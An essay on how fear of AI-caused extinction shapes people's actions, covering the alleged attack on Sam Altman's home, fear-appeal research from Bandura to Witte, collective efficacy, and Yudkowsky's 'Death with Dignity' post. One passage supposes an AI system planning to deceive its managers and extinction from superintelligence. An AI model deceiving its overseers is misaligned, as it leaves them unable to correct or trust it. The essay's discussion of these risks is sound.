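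These decisions could still turn out badly for the people who made them. If the forecasts are wrong, a student who dropped out can often return to university, but someone who reaches 70 without savings can't make up the lost years of saving.

### When alarmed people do harm

The main objection to raising the alarm is that frightened people may do something rash or harmful. The AI companies may be the most important example. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what powerful AI might do in the wrong hands, and the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI to put more weight on safety. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence, by getting people interested in it and by influencing the decision to start OpenAI. He may have been teasing, but if he was even partly right, some people responded to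 Yudkowsky's warnings by building what he had warned about. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that response in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, since "anyone" includes well-meaning builders.

A man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home in San Francisco in April 2026 had recently written of his fear that AI would "lead to human extinction", according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026). The attack injured nobody. 1News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO home charged with attempted murder* (2026) reports that state prosecutors charged the 20-year-old with trying to kill Altman and a security guard. The federal complaint, as summarised in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleges that he travelled from Texas to kill Altman and was carrying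 a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors.

He has pleaded not guilty. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), his lawyers say he was having an acute mental health crisis and that the case is "a property crime at best". If the allegations are true, he thought violence would change the outcome, so he was neither helpless nor a fatalist. That belief was dangerous and badly mistaken, because killing one chief executive would not have stopped his company, let alone its competitors.

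In an earlier scare, in November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat. Wired reported that the alleged threat involved a man who had been associated with Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. The group said he had renounced non-violence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police.

Threats against AI companies have since become more common, as Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*. San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Fear of extinction does not explain all of them. One man who allegedly threatened the families of Anthropic's employees had applied for a job there under a false name, and said he was punishing the company for a theft.

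PauseAI condemned the attack on Altman's home, calling violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for" in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). The group said that the suspect had joined its public chat forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had taken no other part in its work. Moderators had warned him about one of the messages. PauseAI also argued that peaceful campaigns make violence less likely, because without them people with real concerns may end up acting alone and without support. PauseAI has an obvious interest in making this argument, but Stop AI's warning to the police is an example of a group noticing a dangerous member and acting.

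The objection applies more strongly to Yudkowsky, because he wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to enforce a ban by destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike. He has repeatedly said that he means lawful force by states, and that violence by individuals would be wrong and achieve nothing. A reader who believes that everyone is about to die might ignore that distinction. But softer warnings would not remove this risk entirely, since the danger also frightens people who have never read him. Altman himself wrote after the attack that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

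Neither side can settle how often alarm leads to harm by listing cases, because nobody knows how many people are alarmed. In the Public First poll, 17% of American adults thought destruction almost certain, which would amount to more than 40 million people nationwide. Police and reporters would probably notice nearly every serious attack on an AI executive, so violence must be extremely rare among people who hold that belief, although even one attack could be deadly. Useful acts are much harder to count, because no newspaper would report the pharmacist's letter to her representative. The news would also miss someone who read the book, lay awake for a night and then did nothing.

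It is also hard to know what the people in these cases would have done without the alarm. Blair might have left MIT for another interesting job, and the man accused of attacking Altman's home might have fixed on a different enemy during a crisis. Researchers can test the effect of alarm by randomly assigning people frightening or hopeful articles and comparing what they do next, but such an experiment cannot reproduce years of living with the belief. Even when alarm clearly led someone to act, it may take years to learn whether the act was useful. The employees who signed the July letter asked for tools that governments have yet to build, and if no government ever builds them, the letter will have achieved little.

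## The view that fear helps only when people see something they can do

Expecting a catastrophe may make some people give up, as LeCun fears, and move others to act, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope. A long line of psychological research suggests that the difference depends on whether frightened people see something they can do that would help. Fear gives those who do a reason to act, while those who don't can only try to manage their fear.

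Most of this research is about smoking, vaccination, phobias and similar matters. Applied to AI, it predicts that two people who find the same forecast equally frightening will behave differently if their beliefs about efficacy differ.

### Bandura's theory of self-efficacy

The psychologist Albert Bandura based his theory in *Self-efficacy: Toward a Unifying Theory of Behavioral Change* (1977) on the distinction between self-efficacy and response efficacy, which he called an outcome expectation.

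People tend to avoid tasks they think are beyond them, so self-efficacy affects whether they start. It also affects how hard they try and how long they keep going. Suppose the pharmacist's first letter to her representative gets no reply. If she doubts she can write a persuasive letter, she will probably take the silence as proof and stop. If she is confident, she is more likely to blame the timing and write again. Writing again gives her more practice and more chances to succeed, which tends to justify her confidence. Bandura thought that people need skill and a reason to use it as well as confidence.

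He named four sources of self-efficacy. The strongest is success at the task, particularly success that took some effort, because people who have had only easy successes are quickly discouraged. Watching others succeed also helps, provided they seem similar to oneself. Persuasion can raise confidence too, but the first failure may undo it. Finally, people judge their ability partly by how their bodies react, and may take a racing heart or trembling hands as a sign that they can't cope.

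Someone worried about AI can succeed at small tasks, such as writing a clear letter, even if she never learns whether they did any good. For most people, a hunger striker is a poor model because they can't imagine doing the same. A pharmacist would find a better model in another pharmacist who has given evidence to a committee. A reader who has lost sleep over a forecast may take her exhaustion as a sign that she isn't capable of doing anything about it, so a frightening message could lower her self-efficacy without mentioning her abilities.

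Bandura, Nancy Adams and Janice Beyer tested the theory in 1977 on adults with a severe fear of snakes. Some handled a boa constrictor step by step with a therapist's help, some watched the therapist handle it, and others had no treatment. The people who had handled the snake themselves gained the most confidence and could do the most with a snake afterwards. People also predicted fairly well which tasks they would manage. But a phobia is an easy case for the theory because the patient can touch the snake repeatedly and see that nothing bad happens, whereas nobody can practise preventing an AI catastrophe.

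Confidence can also hurt performance. Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues (2002) had students play repeated rounds of Mastermind, a code-breaking game, and found that players who had grown more confident tended to do worse in the next round, apparently because they became careless.

### Two models of how people respond to a threat

The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 and revised it in 1983 to include Bandura's concept of self-efficacy. According to the theory, a person who learns of a threat makes two appraisals. In the threat appraisal, she judges how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her, and weighs this against what she gains by carrying on as before. In the coping appraisal, she judges whether the recommended action would work and whether she could do it, and weighs this against the drawbacks of doing it. Together, the appraisals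 determine how motivated she is to protect herself. Fear plays only a small part, mainly by making the threat seem more serious.

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, gave fear a larger part in her extended parallel process model (1992). *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* describes the steps roughly as follows:

1. The reader judges whether the threat is serious and likely to affect her. If it seems trivial, she ignores the message and never considers the remedy.
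2. If the threat seems serious enough, she becomes afraid and judges her efficacy, asking herself whether the recommended action would work and whether she could do it.
3. If her efficacy seems high, she tries to reduce the danger. Witte called this danger control.
4. If her efficacy seems low, she tries to reduce her fear instead. Witte called this fear control. A driver who has seen a frightening film about texting might persuade himself that he can text safely.

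*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists other kinds of fear control, including avoiding the subject, playing down the threat and rejecting the message. Psychologists noticed such reactions long before Witte. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach reported in 1953 that people who hear alarming messages may stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or forget the message and deny that it matters.

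Someone who is afraid of AI might mute the news or decide that the forecasters only want to sell books. But people also reject forecasts for good reasons, and an observer can rarely tell from a rejection whether fear caused it. A person may also sign every online petition about AI mostly because it calms her, and a survey that counted signatures would record this as action against the danger.

The model also offers a different explanation for the disbelief that PauseAI complains about. If Witte is right, some people don't believe the warning because they see nothing they could do about the danger. A plainer warning might then make them deny the danger more firmly, while giving them something useful to do might make it easier for them to admit that it is real.

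### Two readers of the same forecast

Suppose the pharmacist and a colleague both read and believe a forecast that gives superintelligent AI a 40% chance of killing everyone within fifteen years. The scores here are invented and run from 0 to 10. Each reader rates the severity of the threat at 10 and her own vulnerability at 4, for an average threat score of 7.

The pharmacist has heard that a state committee is drafting compulsory safety tests for AI and wants written evidence from people who know how drug trials work. She rates her ability to write it at 9 and the good it would do at 7, for an average efficacy of 8. Her colleague hasn't heard of the committee and can think of nothing more specific than "speaking out". The colleague rates her ability to do that at 4 and the good it would do at 2, for an average of 3. Later they both read a second forecast that puts the chance at 80%, which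 raises their vulnerability ratings to 8 and their threat ratings to 9.

A simple version of Rogers's theory predicts motivation by multiplying threat by efficacy. This leaves out costs and rewards, but it keeps his idea that a threat motivates people more when they can cope with it. Witte's model can be represented by subtracting threat from efficacy, with a positive result predicting danger control and a negative one predicting fear control.

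| Reader | Threat | Efficacy | Rogers: threat × efficacy | Witte: efficacy − threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, first forecast | 7 | 8 | 56 (likely to act) | +1 (acts) |
| Colleague, first forecast | 7 | 3 | 21 (unlikely to act) | −4 (avoids) |
| Pharmacist, second forecast | 9 | 8 | 72 (more likely to act) | −1 (avoids) |
| Colleague, second forecast | 9 | 3 | 27 (still unlikely to act) | −6 (avoids) |

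Both models predict that the pharmacist will write to the committee after the first forecast. They differ slightly about her colleague, who lacks motivation in Rogers's theory but avoids the subject in Witte's model. Both models suggest telling the colleague about the committee.

The models differ more on the second forecast. In this simple version of Rogers's theory, more alarm makes the pharmacist more likely to act. In Witte's model it moves her from action to avoidance, even though she can write as well as before and the committee still wants her evidence. LeCun could therefore cite her as an example of alarm doing harm if Witte's model is right, or Soares as an example of it doing good if Rogers's is.

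Rogers's revised theory is closer to Witte's than the multiplication makes it seem, since he allowed that a greater threat might reduce the motivation of people who can't cope. A weakness of Witte's subtraction is that nobody knows how many points of efficacy offset a point of threat. A researcher can therefore fit the model to whatever the pharmacist does, by concluding that her efficacy was high enough if she acts and too low if she doesn't. The model is easier to test on groups, by giving some people information about what they can do and withholding it from others.

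### Does fear without efficacy backfire?

Researchers have run many experiments of this kind, mostly on health. A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. The usual measure of its effect is *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores). At a *d* of 0.29, the average person who received the fear appeal scores higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

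In *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), Witte and Mike Allen pooled experiments and found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when they came with strong efficacy messages, and provoked the most defensive reactions when they came with weak ones. Bigsby and Albarracín converted their results to a common scale in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022). On that scale, statements that the recommended action works raised people's intentions by a *d* of 0.34 in 24 comparisons and their behaviour by 0.26 in 12. Statements that people could carry out the action had almost the same effects. But Witte and Allen's final analysis counted a message as high in efficacy if it contained either kind of statement, so it can't show whether people need both.

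*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used a stricter standard, including only experiments that varied threat and efficacy in every combination and measured people's behaviour, not their thoughts or intentions. Six studies qualified. A more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and greater efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). This fits the colleague in the example, who was frightened but knew of nothing to do. It also gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support, because telling people what to do had no detectable effect unless they also heard about a serious threat.

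Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, judged fear appeals more favourably, based on a much larger pool of 248 samples and 27,372 people. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined was 0.29. It was 0.43 for messages with a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for messages without one. They concluded that fear appeals still work without such a statement, though less well, and that there were "no identified circumstances" in which they backfired.

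Bigsby and Albarracín left out attitudes and found an average effect of 0.31 across 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the recommended action works, and 0.18 when they didn't. Their agreement with Tannenbaum and colleagues is only partly independent, because Dolores Albarracín worked on both reviews and the later one started from the earlier one's list of studies.

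| Review | What it pooled | Effect of fear with efficacy | Effect of fear without efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies of behaviour | 0.31 | None detected |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 246 samples coded for efficacy; attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 141 comparisons coded for response efficacy; intentions and behaviour | 0.35 | 0.18 |

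Researchers still disagree about when fear appeals help. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* describes an emerging consensus that they help only in rare circumstances, and draws on work by Ruiter and Kok. Other researchers cite the larger reviews in reply.

The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "without efficacy". In the larger reviews, it means that the message did not mention efficacy, though its readers may already have had a strong sense of it. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung, for example, already knows that quitting would help. In the studies that Peters and colleagues chose, the experimenters deliberately set efficacy low. People who read that AI may kill everyone are probably closer to this condition, because few of them know of anything that would help. The effects of 0.21 and 0.18 for messages that did not mention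 efficacy may therefore overestimate how well such messages work for AI.

Some experiments went further and told people that the recommended action was unreliable, for example that they could catch HIV even while using a condom. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons of this kind, with an average effect of 0.23, so even these messages did not backfire on average. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few comparisons, and suggest that experimenters may have made the frightening messages more persuasive in ways other than fear.

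Single experiments are a poor guide because their results conflict. Among the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues list, one on smoking found that a threat had no effect on people in a low-efficacy group of 277 (*d* = −0.01) and a large effect in a high-efficacy group of 278 (0.81). One on bulimia found that a threat backfired when efficacy was low (−0.60), but with only 22 people. One on exercise found the largest effect of all (1.42) among 40 people who had received no efficacy message.

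The averages could also hide a backfire in particular cases. Some of the pooled messages mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as a suntan. Their average effect was −0.11, with a margin of error from −0.41 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with either a modest backfire or a modest benefit. An AI researcher is in a similar position when she hears that her work may kill everyone and that she should leave a job she is proud of.

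On the second forecast in the example, Tannenbaum and colleagues compared very frightening messages with moderately frightening ones in 21 samples and found almost no difference (*d* = −0.05). On average, the extra fear neither motivated people, as the multiplication predicts, nor led them to avoidance. But the margin of error was wide, and the average would look the same if some people became more active and others less.

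Fear appeals worked about twice as well for things people do once, such as getting vaccinated (effect size 0.43), as for things they must keep doing, such as exercising (0.21). Fear appeals about AI should therefore be better at getting signatures than at sustaining years of campaigning. In about four fifths of the samples, researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message, so fewer tested whether the effect lasts. The effects persisted in the 14 samples where the message mentioned death and researchers waited more than two weeks (0.35), but this is still a short time compared with years of expecting a catastrophe.

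### Whether it is enough to tell people they can act

Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals were not detectably more effective when they told people they were able to carry out the recommended action. The effect was 0.29 with such a statement and 0.31 without one. This is only weak evidence against Bandura, because just one of the 84 papers they reviewed varied this information separately from information about whether the action works. Nearly all the others varied both together or neither.

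People can also be told that they can do something without believing it. Bigsby and Albarracín report that an earlier review by Sheeran and colleagues (2014) covered interventions that changed people's beliefs. Those that raised only response efficacy had an effect of 0.38, while those that also raised self-efficacy had an effect of 0.98. Each figure comes from only seven or eight comparisons, but the difference fits Bandura's view that persuasion is a weaker source of self-efficacy than success.

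*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) gives another example of information that failed to persuade. The researchers randomly assigned 230 people in Mexico and Chile to three versions of a Red Cross course on preventing chronic disease. One version described only the dangers of smoking, drinking, poor diet and inactivity. The other two also described the benefits of changing and gave practical advice, such as how to do squats, either before or after the warnings. People's intentions to change did not differ significantly between the versions, though the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest difference. People who believed more strongly in their own efficacy intended to change more, whichever version they had seen.

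If the same is true of AI, adding "and you can help" to a forecast will do little for a reader who has never tried to influence anything. Helping her write one letter might do more, because she would then have a success of her own to draw on.

*AI anxiety and AI learning intention among Chinese university students* (Wu and He, 2026) applied Rogers's theory to AI. The researchers surveyed 350 undergraduates in mainland China about the threat AI posed to their skills and careers, and about learning to use AI as a remedy. Students were more motivated to improve their AI skills if they saw a more serious threat or were more confident that they could learn. More anxious students were also slightly more motivated. Response efficacy, the belief that learning AI would help, was not significantly associated with motivation once the researchers controlled for the other beliefs.

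Bigsby and Albarracín found the reverse, that response efficacy was the part that mattered. Wu and He suggest that students may accept in general that learning AI is useful, but not strongly enough to motivate them. Their data offer limited support for this, because the average answer to every question, including those on response efficacy, was between 4.2 and 4.7 on a seven-point scale, which is only mild agreement. They also surveyed students only once, so motivated students may have become confident by studying AI, rather than becoming motivated because they were confident. The survey measured whether students intended to learn about AI, not whether they did, and it did not ask about catastrophe.

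### When the threat is to everyone

The least believable number in the example is the pharmacist's rating of 7 for how much good her evidence would do. A smoker who quits lowers his own risk of cancer whatever other smokers do, and a student who learns to use AI improves her own prospects. The pharmacist can lower her risk of dying in an AI catastrophe only by lowering everyone's, and one submission to a committee would lower it only slightly. If she honestly rated the good it would do at 0, her efficacy score would fall to 4.5, well below her threat score of 7. Witte's model would then predict that she, like nearly everyone else who takes the forecast seriously, would avoid thinking about the threat.

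There is some evidence that fear appeals work less well for shared threats. In Bigsby and Albarracín's review, the effect of fear appeals was 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for environmental and social problems, in 11 comparisons with 2,228 people. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect for such problems, 0.24, possibly because they also counted changes in attitude. Fear appeals may make people care more about a shared threat without leading them to do more about it.

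Yet people join campaigns in which each person makes almost no difference. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (2008), by Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears, pooled 182 results from research on protest and similar action to find out why. People were more willing to take part when they felt that their group had suffered an injustice, when they identified with the group, and when they believed that it could succeed by acting together, a belief called collective efficacy. Each of the three correlated with collective action at roughly 0.35, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

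If the pharmacist expects her professional association to win, collective efficacy could replace the missing 7. But this gives her a reason to want the association to act, and no obvious reason to act herself, since it may win without her.

Greater collective efficacy can remove a person's own reason to act, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the committee will adopt the tests if it receives at least 1,000 letters, and the association has 2,000 members besides the pharmacist. If each of them has a 50% chance of writing, there is about a 1 in 56 chance that exactly 999 write and her letter decides the matter. If each has a 60% chance of writing, the association is practically certain to succeed, and the chance that her letter decides the matter is practically zero. Real committees rarely have such a threshold, and each extra letter probably adds a little weight, but people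 can still reason that others will do the work.

Van Zomeren, Tamar Saguy and Fabian Schellhaas (2013) proposed that participative efficacy fills this gap. This is a person's belief that her own contribution makes a difference to the group's effort. In their research, it helped predict people's willingness to take part even after they controlled for collective efficacy. The pharmacist might have this belief because she is the only member who has run a drug trial, or because two colleagues will write if she does. She does not have to believe that she will personally prevent a catastrophe. Organisers can strengthen the belief by giving people separate jobs, whereas someone asked to sign a long petition may easily think her signature is unnecessary.

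A shared identity may be harder to create. Much of the research on collective action concerns groups with a common grievance, such as workers, women or ethnic minorities, whose members already see themselves as a group and know whom they want to change. A threat to all of humanity creates no such group. The employees who signed the July letter about pacing AI development did share an industry, and they could see colleagues' names on the list. Most people who worry about extinction have no comparable group unless they join one like PauseAI.

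None of these theories easily explains people like Yudkowsky, who kept campaigning after his "Death with Dignity" post. The post suggests an extreme threat and very little collective efficacy, and Witte's model would predict denial or avoidance under those conditions. Yudkowsky may have thought his chances were better than he said, or had a reason to act that did not depend on them.

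## The view that one should act well whatever the odds

Some people who work on AI risk expect the work to fail and have looked for a reason to continue that does not depend on success. Most arrive at the same advice, which is to focus on how good one's contribution is rather than on whether it will be enough. Yudkowsky gave the best-known version on 1 April 2022, in a post announcing a new MIRI strategy called "Death with Dignity".

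### The post and its date

Yudkowsky thought that nobody had a workable way to make a superintelligence safe and that nobody would find one in time. He saw that people might lose the will to go on when "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". He therefore suggested a goal they could reach, helping humanity die with slightly more dignity than it would have without them.

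One of Yudkowsky's examples was Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks. Yudkowsky expected that Olah's work would at best let somebody warn the managers of an AI project that their system might be planning to deceive them. He expected the managers to find reasons to carry on. He still thought humanity would die with more dignity if someone had given such a warning than if no one had tried.

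Because of the date, many readers wondered if he was joking, and the post ends with an imaginary reader asking that question. Yudkowsky replies "Why, of course!", and then tells the reader to choose what to believe by working out what is true. He wanted to leave an easy way out for people who might react to the subject by doing something foolish. According to a colleague's explanation, approved by Yudkowsky and Soares, only the title and that last exchange were jokes. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, points out that Yudkowsky had said much the same on other days, including in conversations that MIRI published in late 2021.

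### What a bit of dignity is worth

Yudkowsky proposed measuring dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p* to (1 − *p*), and doubling the odds adds one bit. Moving the odds from 1:99 to 2:98 adds about one bit and raises the probability of survival by one percentage point, from 1% to 2%. Moving them from 1:1 to 2:1 also adds one bit, but raises the probability by about 17 points, from 50% to 67%. The table shows how much adding exactly one bit raises the probability from different starting points.

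| Odds before | Odds after one bit | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:999 | 2:999 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1:99 | 2:99 | 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 1:9 | 2:9 | 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 1:1 | 2:1 | 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 9:1 | 18:1 | 90% | 95% | 5 |

The case for counting in bits is that they add up. Starting from odds of 1:99, seven bits raise the chance of survival to 56%. The first adds one percentage point and the seventh adds 17, but the seventh adds that much only because the other six came before it. Counting in bits gives equal credit to whoever supplied each one. One reader of the post suggested aiming at probability in the long run and using bits as a guide in the short run, while the probability is too low to change visibly.

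One objection is that counting in bits hides how little a bit is worth at long odds. If the other six never come, the first bit adds only one percentage point to the chance of survival. Yudkowsky's own conduct suggests that he saw this and did not value every bit equally. He wrote that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival seemed about 50% likely, because effort mattered more then, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

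People also disagree about how likely humanity is to survive. About a year before the post, five of MIRI's researchers put the risk from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98% in an internal survey. If the remainder is the chance of survival, gaining one bit, which doubles the odds, raises that chance by about 16 percentage points for someone who says 70% but only about 2 for someone who says 98%.

By PauseAI's reasoning, adding even one percentage point to humanity's chances is well worth it. But at these odds that takes a whole bit, or a doubling of the odds, which hardly anyone can achieve. The pharmacist's letter in the earlier treaty example would add about seven millionths of a bit. Counting in bits may encourage the head of a research group who thinks her field could double humanity's odds. It does little for the pharmacist, who would need some other reason to care about writing a good letter.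 Yudkowsky half-jokingly offered such a reason, saying that anybody who earns humanity one point of dignity earns a hundred for themselves.

### The warning against desperate acts

A person who thinks everyone is about to die may feel entitled to try anything, and much of the post argues against this. Suppose someone has a plan that will probably fail, and decides to act as if it will work because otherwise everyone dies anyway. Yudkowsky objected that people who reason like this rarely stop at one convenient assumption, and that when they meet another unwelcome fact, they assume that away too. After three assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, they have a plan that makes sense in one future out of a thousand. He thought that if humanity survived, it would be because some people had kept an accurate view of their situation and were ready to use good luck when it came.

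Counting in bits also gives some protection against reckless plans, although Yudkowsky did not make this argument. Suppose the odds of survival are 1:99, and a group can choose between steady research that is certain to add one bit and a scheme that has a 5% chance of bringing the odds to 1:1 and a 95% chance of halving them. The research raises the chance of survival to 2%. The scheme raises it to an average of 3% but loses an average of 0.6 bits, so the group would choose the scheme if it counted probability but the research if it counted bits.

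If the 5% estimate is accurate, the first group has chosen better. But people tend to overrate their own schemes, and if the true figure is 1%, the scheme is slightly worse than doing nothing. Yudkowsky thought errors of this size were normal. He wrote that a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working in a field this untested has no chance at all.

He rejected lying and crime on similar grounds. He expected any plan that relied on them to fail, so he saw no point in breaking his ethics for one. He argued that if honest people exaggerated how much hope there was, nobody would have reason to believe them later, when cooperation might suddenly become possible. He admitted he had not managed to teach this to some of his admirers. He also accepted that plain talk might drive some people to do unhelpful things, but said he had tried for years to avoid causing panic and that it hadn't particularly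 worked.

### Hope, mood and ordinary life

*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a collection of advice updated in April 2023, records that many people responded to the post by publishing their own ways of coping. They disagree about how much hope to keep, what mood to be in, and how much of an ordinary life to give up.

Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but found its name, "dying with dignity", depressing. When he searched for the phrase, the first results were about terminally ill people who choose to end their lives. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind can try to limit her losses, which usually means losing more slowly. Or she can play to her outs by working out which unlikely draw would let her win and playing so that she can use it if it comes. She knows she will probably lose, but she keeps trying to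 win until the game is over. Ladish also keeps hoping for a glorious future because the thought of it gets him out of bed, whereas Yudkowsky told readers not to set their hearts on survival.

Some readers replied that nobody knows humanity's outs the way a card player knows her deck. Ladish had allowed for this by saying that people without an out should spend their time looking for one. He also defended working on one part of a plan whose other parts may well fail. Suppose survival requires four separate things to go right, each with a 30% chance. The chance of all four is 0.8%. Someone who raises one of them to 60% doubles the overall chance to 1.6%, a gain of about one bit. She can also see whether she is making progress on her part without knowing how the other three are going. Her reasoning differs from the wishful reasoning that Yudkowsky attacked, provided she remembers that the other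 three will probably fail.

Duncan Sabien, who used to work at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning, proposed a different definition of success in "A Way to Be Okay" (2023). He advised people to base their peace of mind on having done the best they could with what they had, because they can control that but not the outcome. One reader compared this to video games that nobody can win, which people still play hard to last longer than they did the time before. The same reader noted that the comparison fails because players can see how long they lasted, but nobody can see humanity's odds. People who try to collect bits of dignity therefore never learn how many they have collected.

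Someone without a score might persuade herself that she is doing well. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, describes in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020) how this can happen unintentionally. Some months into a job as a maths tutor, she realised that she had been training her students to act as if they understood her, and had hidden from herself the signs that they didn't. Someone who wants to feel dignified could similarly learn to choose work that feels serious and to overlook signs that it is useless.

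Soares's blog series "Replacing Guilt", written mostly in 2015, years before "Death with Dignity", argues that guilt is a poor motivation for hard work and that people do better when they act on what they care about. In one post, he tells readers to "detach the grim-o-meter", meaning not to let their mood follow the state of the world. A person who is as grim as the world's problems seem to warrant will be grim all the time, which helps nobody. This advice goes further than Yudkowsky's, which gives people a reason to work while sad. It is also compatible with the hope of Ladish, who says he has detached his own grim-o-meter.

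Yudkowsky returned to the subject in late 2025 with *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, which gives three reasons why he has not gone mad. As a fiction writer, he considers the character driven insane by approaching doom a cliché, and he doesn't want to be one. He does not treat the end of the world as a story about his own feelings. And he has decided to stay sane, partly by refusing to tell himself that a breakdown would be the natural response. He doubts that any of this will help other people and tells them to find their own methods.

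These three methods are meant to prevent collapse rather than to give someone a reason to work, and they don't draw on the ideas of dignity or bits. One reader objected that the hard part is knowing what a sane response would be, particularly for someone whose sense of purpose depended on the world outlasting her. One reply was that staying still and dying quietly is already better than going crazy, and that anyone who thinks of a better plan can switch to it. This is a good answer for someone afraid of losing control, but it doesn't help someone who is merely discouraged.

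Salamon was more concerned about people who respond to AI risk by giving up too much. In her 2020 essay she guessed that coming to take the singularity seriously is often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. She described CFAR's work as an attempt to help people keep their common sense and ordinary decency while they do so. Two years later, Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, asked which parts of normal life a person should suspend for AI risk, and said that it depends on two things:

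- How long the emergency will last. Skipping sleep may help someone who has five hours to solve a problem, but not someone who has a year.
- How well people know what to do. Someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage can sensibly work long hours at a job that dulls her mind. If nobody knows what would help, general abilities such as broad knowledge, honesty and experience of finishing projects are more likely to prove useful than a narrow effort.

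Salamon thought that the most dangerous period might be a couple of years away or more than thirty, and that people poorly understood how to make AI safe. So she wanted them to keep their hobbies and friendships, and to have children if they wished. She had seen people exhaust themselves on more or less random machine learning internships because they thought AI risk required it. Her argument depends more on people's poor understanding than on the chance that the danger is decades away, so the shorter forecasts since 2022 only partly weaken it. It would weaken more if someone found a way to make AI safe that mainly required long hours.

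Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied in the comments that many people need nearly the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves and could do harder things without breaking. He also disliked treating AI and daily life as separate, since a parent who saves for her children's education has the same reason to care whether AI kills them.

Mowshowitz gave the most practical advice, in a 2023 post for people worried about AI. He told them to keep saving for retirement, to have children if they want them, and not to run up debts in the hope that the world will end before they have to repay them. His rule is roughly to avoid choices that would be disastrous if life went on as normal. Soares, who does not save for retirement, evidently disagrees about saving. Mowshowitz's advice is less demanding than Yudkowsky's, because a person can follow it without doing anything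 about AI.

### Whether low odds sap effort

Some readers found "Death with Dignity" demoralising. One said it had brought them to tears, and another said that trying to die with dignity is emotionally the same as giving up. Psychologists who study achievement would expect many people to react like this. According to expectancy-value theory, the effort a person puts into a task depends on how likely she thinks she is to succeed and how much she values success. In the simplest version the two are multiplied, so a person who thinks she has almost no chance of succeeding will make little effort, even if she values success very highly.

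The psychologist John Atkinson proposed a more specific formula in 1957. He assumed that people take more pride in succeeding at harder tasks, so that the value of success is 1 − *P*, where *P* is the chance of it. Motivation then varies with *P* × (1 − *P*), which peaks at 0.25 at even odds and falls to about 0.01 when the chance of success is 1%. By coincidence, the same expression gives the slope of Yudkowsky's curve, which is the rate at which probability rises with log-odds. If Atkinson was right, people lose motivation at long odds in the same proportion as their efforts lose effect. This may be sensible when the prize is pride, but it is a mistake when survival is at stake, because survival is worth the same whatever the odds.

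Yudkowsky can reply that Atkinson's *P* is the chance of success at whatever a person is trying to do. A researcher may give herself one chance in a thousand of saving the world but an even chance of publishing a correct account of why a safety method fails. So Atkinson's theory supports changing the goal, as long as she values the new one. Ladish's complaint is about this condition. Dignity counted for nothing to him compared with dying, and people aren't motivated by a good chance of getting something they consider worthless.

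An experiment by the psychologist Norman Feather, published in 1961, suggests that the same odds discourage some people and not others. He gave male students a puzzle without telling them it was impossible, and told some that 70% of students could solve it and others that only 5% could. Students who were keen to achieve and had little anxiety about tests gave up sooner if told 5%. Anxious students with less desire to achieve kept trying longer if told 5%, perhaps because it is less shameful to fail at something almost nobody can do. Their response resembles the relief some readers found in Yudkowsky's post, but the students were working for only a few minutes on a puzzle with nothing at stake.

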